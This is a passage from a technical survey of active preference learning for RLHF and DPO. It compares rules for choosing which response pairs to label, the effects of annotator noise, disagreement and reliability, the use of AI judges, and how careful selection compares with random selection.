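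A smaller test gives more direct evidence about the choice of opponent. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of ordinary iterative DPO. The first drew both responses from the latest policy, and the second drew one from the latest policy and one from the reference model. After the second round, both versions beat the reference model about 87% of the time. After the third, the first version beat it 91% of the time and the second 89%. The rewards of the second version's responses hardly changed between those rounds. Comparing the policy with an outdated opponent seems to have stopped it from improving much beyond that opponent, as the theory predicts.

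### Keeping exploration above a baseline

An algorithm with low total regret can still show its first users many bad pairs. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) address this in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* for a system that replaces one its users already find acceptable. They score each response by its chance of beating the best one available, so the best response scores 0.5. At every point, the scores of the better response in each pair so far must add up to at least a set share, such as 95%, of what the old system's responses would have scored.

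Their linear algorithm adds a safety budget to MaxInP. Suppose the old system's response scores 0.45, so each round must score at least $0.95\times0.45=0.4275$ on average. MaxInP proposes its most uncertain pair. If the pair's average reward could be as much as $c$ below the best, its better member still scores at least $0.5-c/4$. At $c=1$ that minimum is 0.25, which is 0.1775 below the required average and would use up that much of the budget.

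The budget starts at zero, so the algorithm has to fall back on the old system's response. The constraint counts only the better response on display, so the algorithm can pair the old response with any promising partner. It chooses the partner that makes the comparison most uncertain, because comparing the old response with itself would be safe but would give no information. Each fallback adds $0.05\times0.45=0.0225$ to the budget, so eight of them add enough to show the risky pair. The answers to these comparisons also reduce $c$. Once $c$ falls to 0.25, the proposed pair scores at least 0.4375 and needs no budget.

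Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every round and the number of fallbacks stays below a limit that doesn't depend on how long the system runs. The extra regret therefore has such a limit too. But it grows with $1/\kappa^2$, and $1/\kappa$ grows exponentially with the reward range, so this guarantee has the exponential dependence that SE-POPO was designed to remove.

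In simulations with 50 options per round and 10,000 rounds, plain MaxInP fell to 84% of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of plain MaxInP. Always showing the baseline would have had 3.5 times the conservative version's regret. Deb and colleagues used much narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, so the proof does not guarantee the safety seen in these runs. They did not test language models. The constraint allows one response in every pair to be terrible, which may be acceptable for search results but is a serious limitation if users might act on bad medical advice.

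## Should the two responses be close in quality or far apart?

Many selection rules score a pair of responses using the estimated difference in their rewards, $m$, and the margin of error on that estimate, $w$. The true difference probably lies between $m-w$ and $m+w$. A large $w$ is usually a reason to query a pair. Researchers disagree about how to use $m$. Some rules subtract it from the score, some ignore it and others add it.

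Suppose the estimated rewards of three responses are 3 ± 0.5 for A, 2 ± 1 for B and 0 ± 1 for C. For simplicity, the margin of error for a pair is the sum of the two margins.

| Pair | $m$ | $w$ | $w-m$ | $w+m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| A and C | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

A rule that subtracts $m$ chooses A and B, the closest pair. A rule that uses only $w$ chooses B and C, and a rule that adds $m$ chooses A and C, the pair farthest apart.

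### The case for near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun aim to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a collection. The prediction for a pair is settled once its interval excludes zero. The interval for A and C runs from 1.5 to 4.5, so A is almost certainly better and another label would not change the prediction. The interval for A and B runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so its margin of error still has to shrink by 0.5. Their greedy rule always queries the pair whose margin has to shrink the most, which is the one with the largest $w-m$.

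D-optimality and G-optimality are criteria for narrowing intervals, regardless of whether those intervals contain zero. The estimated rewards affect them only through the factor $p(1-p)$. Under a rule that always queries the widest interval, this factor even causes near-ties to be queried less often than lopsided comparisons. A lopsided comparison gives less information, so its interval narrows more slowly and it is queried more often.

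Zhao and Jun give a simple case in which the widest-interval rule needs far more labels than the greedy rule. Suppose each of $d=100$ pairs measures a different direction of the reward model. In 99 of them the true reward difference is 1, and in the last it is $\epsilon=0.1$, so the better response wins 52.5% of the time. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the last pair needs on the order of 100 labels and each of the others needs on the order of one. The widest-interval rule keeps all the intervals about equally narrow, so it gives every pair at least 100 labels, for a total of order $d/\epsilon^2=10{,}000$. The greedy rule drops each easy pair as soon as its interval excludes zero, so its total is of order $d+1/\epsilon^2=200$.

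These orders leave out constants and logarithms. With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, the totals are about 9.7 million and 170,000. The ratio is similar, but both totals are far more than most developers could afford for 100 pairs. Small differences also require many queries in other analyses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* gives a bound of order $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries, where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward between the best response and the alternatives.

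Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm. In each round, it labels pairs until the estimates are about as precise as a set threshold, drops every pair whose estimated difference exceeds the threshold, and then halves the threshold. They prove that the leading term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the minimum for any equally reliable method. That factor is about 19 if the largest reward difference is 5, and about 2,750 if it is 10. The algorithm also needs a warm-up, which would take more than 200 million labels in the example with 100 directions. In their simulations, they used a practical version with a warm-up of five labels per direction.

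Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human preferences from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They trained a linear reward head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, requesting labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, D-optimality, the widest-interval rule and two other methods. D-optimality improved quickly and then leveled off. Choosing the pair with the smallest $m$, which amounts to the entropy rule, started slowly but had roughly caught up with the greedy rule by the end. That makes sense, since $w$ is large for most pairs early on and $m$ matters more once the intervals are narrow.

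They then used each reward head to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three label budgets. But its lead over D-optimality was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

These results have two limitations. Each prompt came with one ready-made pair of responses, so the rules chose only which prompts to label, not which responses to compare. Zhao and Jun also did not train a policy, and they leave open how a better reward model affects the final language model.

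Their simulations show that choosing near-ties works poorly if the rule ignores $w$. In one simulation, 40 of the 100 pairs had very small reward differences, and those 40 all tested the same direction. Choosing the pairs with the smallest $m$ concentrated the labels on these 40 and did much worse than every other method, because the remaining directions got few labels.

Exact ties are a problem even for the greedy rule, and the theory assumes that there are none. If two summaries are equally good, their interval should keep containing zero no matter how many labels the developer buys. The pair's score falls as $w$ shrinks, so the greedy rule moves on to other pairs, which the entropy rule doesn't do. But the labels spent on the tied pair still bring little benefit. Even in the 100-pair example, a wrong prediction about the hardest pair loses only 0.1 units of reward, a tenth of the loss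 for any other pair.

### The case for moderate gaps

Shen and colleagues recommend comparing responses with moderate differences in reward. One comparison provides information $p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response is preferred and $\delta$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is larger when the rewards are close, and $\delta\delta^\top$ is larger when the features are very different. Increasing one factor usually decreases the other, because responses with very different features tend to have different rewards.

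Suppose the reward depends on a single feature with a weight of 1, so that the difference in the feature equals the difference in reward. The information from one label is then $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference.

| Difference in reward | Better response wins | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

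The best difference is about 2.4, which makes for a more lopsided comparison than "moderate" suggests. The near-tie in the first row gives almost no information because the two responses are nearly identical.

With several features, a near-tie can be very informative. Suppose annotators value accuracy and warmth equally, with a weight of 1 on each, and one response is 2 units more accurate but 2 units colder than the other. The rewards are equal, so $p(1-p)=0.25$, and the squared length of $\delta$ is 8. Their product is 2 units of information. If the first response were instead 2 units more accurate and equally warm, the product would be only 0.42. The near-tie is useful because the answer shows how annotators trade accuracy against warmth.

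The entropy rule can't distinguish this kind of near-tie from a comparison of two near-copies. That may be why it did worse than D-optimality in Shen and colleagues' experiments. It also improved the most when they allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which are rarely near-copies. In a two-dimensional simulation, the opposite rule, which chooses the pair with the largest predicted difference in reward, kept comparing a few extreme points with many others.

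### The case for large gaps

The arguments so far are about learning a reward model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) study what a policy learns from a pair. They hypothesize that a difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a policy, even if the policy can already write something better than both.

The first test used a quality that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, since it trained the model to imitate those responses. When the model was instead trained with DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered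 the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they paired a response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version and assumed that the larger model's response was better, so they needed no annotator. The average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 of labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs.

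They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Suppose a student model is right 80% of the time and two teachers are right 60% and 53% of the time. Each model is a vector of weights, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between that vector and the true weights, which is 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one, so the net push toward the true weights is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The teachers' errors also push the student in other directions, but with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own errors. The student therefore improves if training stops before the teachers' errors add up.

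Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and used GPT-4o scores from 1 to 5 to measure the average quality gap between the paired responses. Benchmark performance rose as the average gap grew to about 0.55, then stayed level. Training on the two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models made the model worse. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the ones the trained model could write, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid good behavior. Gains were smaller when the preferred response came from a model much weaker than the one being trained.

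### Why a clear gap gives DPO a stronger push

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial explanation by showing that one step of DPO changes a response's log-probability in proportion to its true chance of winning minus the chance the current policy implies. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the implied chance is 50% for every pair.

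Suppose annotators answer twenty queries about the same pair of responses. If the better response wins 55% of the time, it wins eleven and loses nine on average, which leaves a net push of two answers in its favor. If it wins 95% of the time, it wins nineteen and loses one on average, and the net push is nine times as large. That push shrinks as training raises the implied chance that the better response wins, and it disappears when that chance reaches 95%.

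The formula treats each response separately, but training a language model on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. When Kim and colleagues trained on a whole dataset, many of the preferred responses became less probable, as also happened with the two Qwen datasets that did harm. Kim and colleagues also favor including more high-quality responses, because DPO gets no direct signal about responses that never appear in a comparison. Comparing two weak responses can show which direction is better, but not which of two excellent responses people prefer.

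### A test with thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* turns the delta learning hypothesis into selection rules and compares them with older ones. For each of about 60,000 prompts, thirty open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters generated candidate responses. An ensemble of reward heads estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule chose two responses. An AI judge then scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average score became the preferred response.

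The researchers introduced two rules for choosing responses that are far apart in quality. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling, or DRTS, draws a plausible reward for each response from within its interval and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. In the example with A, B and C, it compares A with C 94% of the time and B with C otherwise. DeltaUCB makes no random draws and picks the pair in which one response has the highest optimistic chance of beating the other, which is the pair with the largest $w+m$.

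Double Thompson Sampling, by contrast, is designed to pick two good responses and would normally compare A with B. The widest-interval rule would normally do the same in these experiments, where it measures width in win probabilities instead of rewards. A simpler method always pairs a response from Qwen 3 32B with one from Qwen 3 0.6B and treats the larger model's response as the better one.

The researchers used each dataset to fine-tune Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The first column of the table gives the fine-tuned policy's gain over the base model's average score of 0.506 on four benchmarks, and the researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 as significant. The second column gives the reward model's gain over the base score of 0.290 on RewardBench 2, where the threshold is 0.02. The last column gives the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for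 the preferred and rejected responses.

| Selection rule | Fine-tuning gain | Reward-model gain | Preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 / 3.56 |
| Widest interval | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 / 3.16 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 / 4.58 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 / 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 / 2.11 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 / 2.92 |
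| Best and worst of all thirty | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 / 1.61 |

For fine-tuning, the four rules with large gaps did far better than the rest. Double Thompson Sampling found excellent responses but compared them with others that were nearly as good. The widest-interval rule mostly chose small, older models, whose quality varies a lot, so it compared mediocre responses. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labels from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 labels from random pairs. As with delta learning, the gains seem to level off as the gap widens. Comparing the best response with the worst did no better than DRTS, even though it required scores for all thirty responses.

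For reward modeling, however, the fixed Qwen pair did much worse than random selection, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. Comparing responses from the same two models on every prompt can indicate how to update a policy, but a reward model has to score many kinds of responses.

The gains of DRTS and DeltaUCB are probably overstated. Across five random seeds, they averaged 0.114 and 0.101 for fine-tuning, still more than double the gain from random selection. For reward modeling, they averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection. The researchers had also tuned each uncertainty-based rule on the benchmarks in the table, while random selection had nothing comparable to tune. Much of the fine-tuning advantage comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, DRTS gains 0.083 and random selection 0.036.

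The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that also learn directly from comparisons.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

With SimPO, DRTS outscored random selection by 0.015, which is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. Large quality gaps therefore seem to help DPO in particular, although DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best results with fewer labels under all three algorithms.

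The pool has to contain large gaps in quality. Restricting it to the fifteen largest models reduced the gain from DRTS with DPO from 0.112 to 0.017, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave a gain of 0.090. A developer who draws all sixteen responses from the current policy may have a pool more like the fifteen largest models. Adding responses from a weaker model would widen the gaps, but the data would no longer be fully on-policy.

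### Different aims call for different gaps

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Ranking every pair correctly requires spending most of the labels on near-ties, because clear cases need few. Moderate gaps are best for estimating the size of reward differences, and clear gaps change a policy most per label in DPO training. Zhao and Jun measured whether pairs were ranked correctly and never trained a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests neither their rule nor D-optimality, so its poor results for Double Thompson Sampling and the widest-interval rule are not a direct test of the case for near-ties. Its labels also came from an AI judge, so its ranking of methods could change with human annotators, who often find near-ties hard to judge.

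The findings on reward models are harder to reconcile. Shen and colleagues found that choosing the largest predicted difference produced worse reward models than D-optimality did, yet DeltaUCB produced the best reward model in the thirty-model test. This could be because DeltaUCB also favors uncertain responses, or because its pool was far more varied than ten responses from one model. But DeltaUCB's five-run average was no better than that of random selection, so the evidence that large gaps help reward models is weak.

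The best gap may also change during training. Chen and colleagues found that a policy improved less in its third round when it kept facing an outdated opponent, which seems to contradict the delta learning results. Kim and colleagues' formula may explain both findings, since a lopsided pair gives a strong push only until the policy has learned to predict the result. Large gaps might then work best in a first round of DPO, and closer comparisons later. Geng and colleagues trained on one fixed dataset at a time, as did *ActiveUltraFeedback*, so neither tested this.

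## How do annotators' mistakes and disagreements change the choice?

Most of the selection rules so far assume that all annotators answer according to the same Bradley-Terry curve. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this assumption as idealized and examines how closely real annotators match it.

The curve is accurate in one respect, since people do disagree more about close pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators judged each pair and rated how strongly they preferred one response. When all the other annotators of a pair chose the same response, the remaining annotator was more likely to choose it too if the others preferred it strongly. The correlation was only 0.30, over 57,566 votes.

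Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry curve increase the number of labels needed but don't mislead the reward model in the long run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so about a third favored the worse response. The scaling trend under study still held, though the paper suggests that averaging out the noise probably takes more comparisons.

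People also contradict themselves. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who are given the same choice between risky options twice pick the same option 75–85% of the time. Someone who made independent mistakes on 8–15% of choices would be about that consistent.

A common extension gives each annotator a reliability $b$, which multiplies the reward difference before the curve converts it to a probability. At a difference of 1, an annotator with $b=2$ picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with $b=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. An annotator with $b=0$ is equally likely to pick either response. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a parameter to represent how committed an annotator is to the work.

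### Errors that more labels don't fix

Suppose annotators read for tone and never check facts. When two answers are equally warm but one contains an invented citation, they pick each answer half the time, as if they didn't care about accuracy. More comparisons only make the reward model's estimate that accuracy doesn't matter to them more precise. A selection rule can then make the problem worse, because it stops selecting pairs that differ in accuracy once that estimate looks precise.

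Systematic bias has a similar effect. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment with simulated people who choose between robot movements and give too much weight to rare collisions. In the stronger setting, they treat a 2% risk as if it were 14%. A standard reward model fit these choices by distorting the reward, and its decisions stayed worse than those of a model that estimated the bias along with the reward. But when the simulated people had no such bias, the more flexible model did worse than the standard one.

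### Questions that people can answer

Roboticists ran into the problem of unanswerable questions early. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose queries by volume removal. The robot keeps a collection of plausible reward weights. After each answer, it lowers the probability of the weights that predicted the other answer, and the rule picks the pair that should remove the most probability on average. For two options, that amount is

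$$2\bar p(1-\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted chance that the person picks the first option. Volume removal therefore ranks pairs exactly as predictive entropy does, and it has the same flaw. If the two movements are identical, every set of weights predicts ½, and the score reaches its maximum.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this useless query is always an optimal solution under volume removal. They argue that the method worked in practice because its optimizer usually got stuck on another pair before reaching this one.

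In one example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits this range in half, and so does asking about 2 or 8, so volume removal scores the two questions equally. But nobody can see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1. If the reward falls by 1 for each meter per second away from the person's preferred speed, an answer to the first question gives about 0.007 bits of information about that speed, and an answer to the second gives about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

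Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose the query with the highest mutual information, or information gain, which favors questions the person can answer confidently. They subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

In their user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart when answering these questions, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). They preferred the behavior learned from the information-gain questions in both simulated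 tasks (p < 0.05).

The people in the study did not answer randomly chosen questions, and in the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection. Information gain also treats a question as easy whenever the two options' rewards are far apart. That is reasonable for short robot movements, but two long legal memos can differ greatly in quality and still be hard for a non-lawyer to compare.

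### Telling annotators what to look at

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address inattention in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from a person nearby. An earlier method by the same group detects which features the person neglected in the demonstrations. The new method discards what the robot inferred about those features, so an information-gain rule picks pairs that differ in them. Each query can also include a one-sentence request to focus on the neglected feature.

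In simulations of 20 setups, discarding the misleading estimates raised the reward after five queries by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning. The largest gain in any setup was 30.8%, after four queries.

Twelve people then tried the method with and without each component, answering ten queries per task on two tasks in each condition. Both components improved the learned reward (F, which compares the size of an effect with the unexplained variation, was 126.7 for the discarded estimates and 71.9 for the explanations, both p < 0.001). They helped more together than separately (F = 15.3, p = 0.002). Explanations also made the queries easier to answer, but people did not reliably prefer the conditions that included them.

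These results may be optimistic, because the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features and told participants what the robot should value. Directing attention also has a drawback. When the demonstrations neglected one feature, the explanations helped in the first few simulated queries, but the reward then declined because the answers no longer showed how that feature trades off against the others. Similarly, a developer who told annotators to check only the facts would not learn how much warmth they would give up for accuracy.

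### Choosing the annotator along with the pair

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a separate reliability for each topic. A lawyer might have $b=2$ on contracts and $b=0.5$ on jazz. One answer then adds

$$b^2\,p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

to the Fisher information matrix, where $p$ is that annotator's own chance of picking the first response. At each step, their algorithm considers every combination of pair and annotator, asks for the answer that would raise the determinant most (the D-optimality criterion), and refits the reward model.

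Their model doesn't include prices, so suppose $3 buys either one answer from an expert with $b=2$ or one answer from each of three crowdworkers with $b=1$. The table compares the two purchases for a single pair. Information is the number that multiplies $\delta\delta^\top$.

| Difference in reward | Expert is right | Majority of three is right | Information from expert | Information from all three |
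|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 68% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 88% | 82% | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The expert is always more likely to identify the better response, but for training a reward model, the crowdworkers are the better purchase once the difference exceeds about 0.65. At a difference of 2, even a single crowdworker gives more information than the expert (0.10 against 0.07). The expert picks the better response so consistently that the answers reveal little about how much better it is, whereas the crowdworkers' error rate depends on the size of the difference.

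Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative, and they conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers to judge legal answers. The theorem weakly supports that advice, because their model assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences. Non-lawyers therefore contribute nothing but noise, which is useful only if the developer knows each annotator's reliability and the errors follow the logistic curve.

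In a simulation with 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, the error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when the algorithm chose both pairs and annotators. The error was 1.48 when the algorithm chose only pairs, 2.16 when it chose only annotators, and 3.30 when both were random.

The results with human data were less clear. Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each answer, and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. After training on 5,000 labels, each reward model picked the best of two to four responses to each question. The table shows the average score people had given the chosen responses.

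| What the algorithm chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing only the pairs and assigning annotators at random did worse than random selection at both batch sizes. Perhaps the most informative pairs were also harder to judge, and the annotators assigned to them often judged them badly. Choosing both pairs and annotators did best, but estimating the annotators' reliability required preference data before selection could begin.

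### Asking again or asking something new

The three crowdworkers can each judge a different pair. Suppose the reward model has one unit of information in each of three directions, and every available pair has a reward difference of 1. Three answers about one pair multiply the determinant by 1.59, while one answer about each of three pairs that test different directions multiplies it by 1.71. New pairs are therefore usually a better use of the budget when the reward model allows for noise.

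Repeated labels are more useful when each label has to be correct, for example in a test set. If each annotator is wrong 27% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 18% of the time and a majority of five about 13%. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), a paper on classification, suggests that asking one annotator several times can replace asking several annotators. This works only if the annotator's errors are independent. Someone who always favors the longer response will make the same mistake each time.

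*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) recommends repeating queries most often for items where an AI judge's scores vary most, which are often the items that an information-gain rule avoids. The recommendations differ because the paper's goal is an accurate score for every item, which requires more repetitions for noisy items, while a reward model can learn the same weights from less noisy comparisons of other items.

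Developers can also let annotators answer "about equal" when they have no preference. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold for the smallest difference people notice. With the threshold they used, two equally good options get this answer 46% of the time, and options whose rewards differ by 3 get it 10% of the time, so the answer is evidence that the rewards are close. Offering it consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations, but they left it out of their user study.

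With language models, "no preference" may mean that the annotator couldn't judge the responses, rather than that they seemed equally good. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to answers with no underlying preference. If an annotator can't follow either of two proofs, a separate "can't judge" option would keep that answer from pulling the proofs' rewards together.

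### Sending some pairs to AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so a natural plan is to buy human labels only where the judge is unreliable. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats this as a choice of which judges to call for which prompts, and describes an earlier method that escalates a comparison when the judge's confidence is low. That method misses errors the judge makes with high confidence.

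*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead gives each pair a probability of being sent to a human. The probability depends on predicted preferences, which can come from an AI judge, and is lower for pairs that cost more to label. The developer knows these probabilities, so they can reweight the human answers to correct for the selection, as long as every pair has some chance of being sent.

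A small number of human answers can also correct many AI judgments. *DIAL* (2026) calibrated panels of up to 21 AI judges with 300, 80 or 60 human comparisons, depending on the dataset. With so few labels, a model fitted only to the human answers often has no finite solution. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the tens of millions of pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Automatically curated data improved the reward model, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs had almost no effect.

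Selecting which pairs to compare can undo this kind of calibration. Suppose an AI judge overstates the appeal of long answers by 10 percentage points on casual questions and understates it by 10 points on coding questions. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. If a selection rule then picks casual questions 80% of the time, the judge overstates the appeal of long answers by 6 points on average, and the reward model learns to favor length.

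*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the LLM judge's bias together with the human reward. Some pairs can't separate the two. If the longer answer is also more helpful, the judge's choice may reflect either quality. In the one-dimensional case, if $A$ is the information about the human reward, $D$ is the information about the bias and $C$ measures their overlap, the information left about the human reward after accounting for the bias is $A-C^2/D$. If $A=1$, $D=0.5$ and $C=0.6$, only 0.28 remains. The paper's rule chooses pairs by this remaining information, weighted by its effect on the policy.

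The test of the rule used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers. It included 17 AI judges, with budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret here is the final policy's loss relative to a policy based on separate human data.

| Method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
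| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Policy-weighted, allowing for bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Adjusting for bias reduced regret by 29% compared with the same rule without the adjustment, but accuracy barely improved. The human budgets also leave out 8,575 earlier comparisons that Du and colleagues used to learn what the judges' biases look like. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, the adjusted rule did worse than the one that ignores bias when there was little earlier data, about the same with 960 earlier examples, and better with twice as many.

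### When a divided population looks like noise

Suppose 60% of annotators want gentle feedback on their writing and 40% want blunt feedback, and each person picks their preferred style 95% of the time. Overall, gentle feedback wins 59% of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry curve turns this into a reward difference of 0.36, a mild preference that no annotator has. If the reference policy produces both styles equally often and the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy for that reward is gentle 97% of the time. (With three or more options, the pooled preferences can even form a cycle.)

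After enough answers, every plausible version of the reward model predicts a preference probability of about 0.59. The mutual information is then close to zero, so an information-gain rule stops selecting the pair, as if the answers were random, even though they are highly predictable to anyone who knows the annotator. An entropy rule would waste labels on such pairs, as it does on toss-ups.

Choosing annotators by reliability could make this worse. If the fitted reward scores gentle feedback higher, people who consistently choose blunt feedback look unreliable on that topic, and their estimated $b$ falls toward zero. Dual Active Learning would then stop selecting them, because the information in an answer is proportional to $b^2$.

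Asking the same person the same question again helps distinguish disagreement from noise. In this example, people repeat their own answer about 90% of the time, while two different people agree only 52% of the time. If everyone had the same weak preference, both figures would be 52%. This test requires records of who gave each answer, which many datasets omit. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 at first contained only the average of five annotators' scores, and that a later update added the individual scores.

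With those records, a developer can fit a mixture reward model, which has separate weights for each group. Under this model, one choice between gentle and blunt feedback gives 0.69 bits of information about the annotator's group, so a pair that looked worthless becomes one of the most useful. Zhou and Biyik's active methods failed to beat random selection with crowdsourced labels. They designed their method for a single annotator and leave multiple annotators to future work.

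Separate weights also need more labels. A group that makes up 10% of the annotators provides only 10% of the answers unless the developer asks its members more often. The developer also has to guess the number of groups, and people who agree about feedback may disagree about politics.

A better reward model does not settle whose preferences the policy should follow. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still select one target where several answers were acceptable. In the feedback example, a developer could know the exact split and still train a model that is always gentle. Asking users which style they want would avoid that, but only if the training data include enough good examples of both.

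## Does careful selection beat picking pairs at random?

Compared with random selection, careful selection can save anywhere from none to most of the labeling. Random selection is surprisingly hard to beat because it doesn't rely on uncertainty estimates, which can be wrong, and it automatically covers the kinds of responses the model tends to produce.

### Early results from games and simulated robots

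In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking which of two short clips showed better behavior. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they could label and kept those on which three reward models' predictions varied most.

To test this rule, they repeated the training with random queries, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The rule made performance worse in some tasks, though Gleave and Irving summarize the results as an improvement in about three quarters of them. Collecting every label at the start of training clearly hurt performance. In Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became very long. A 2018 follow-up kept the basic method but dropped the selection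 rule.

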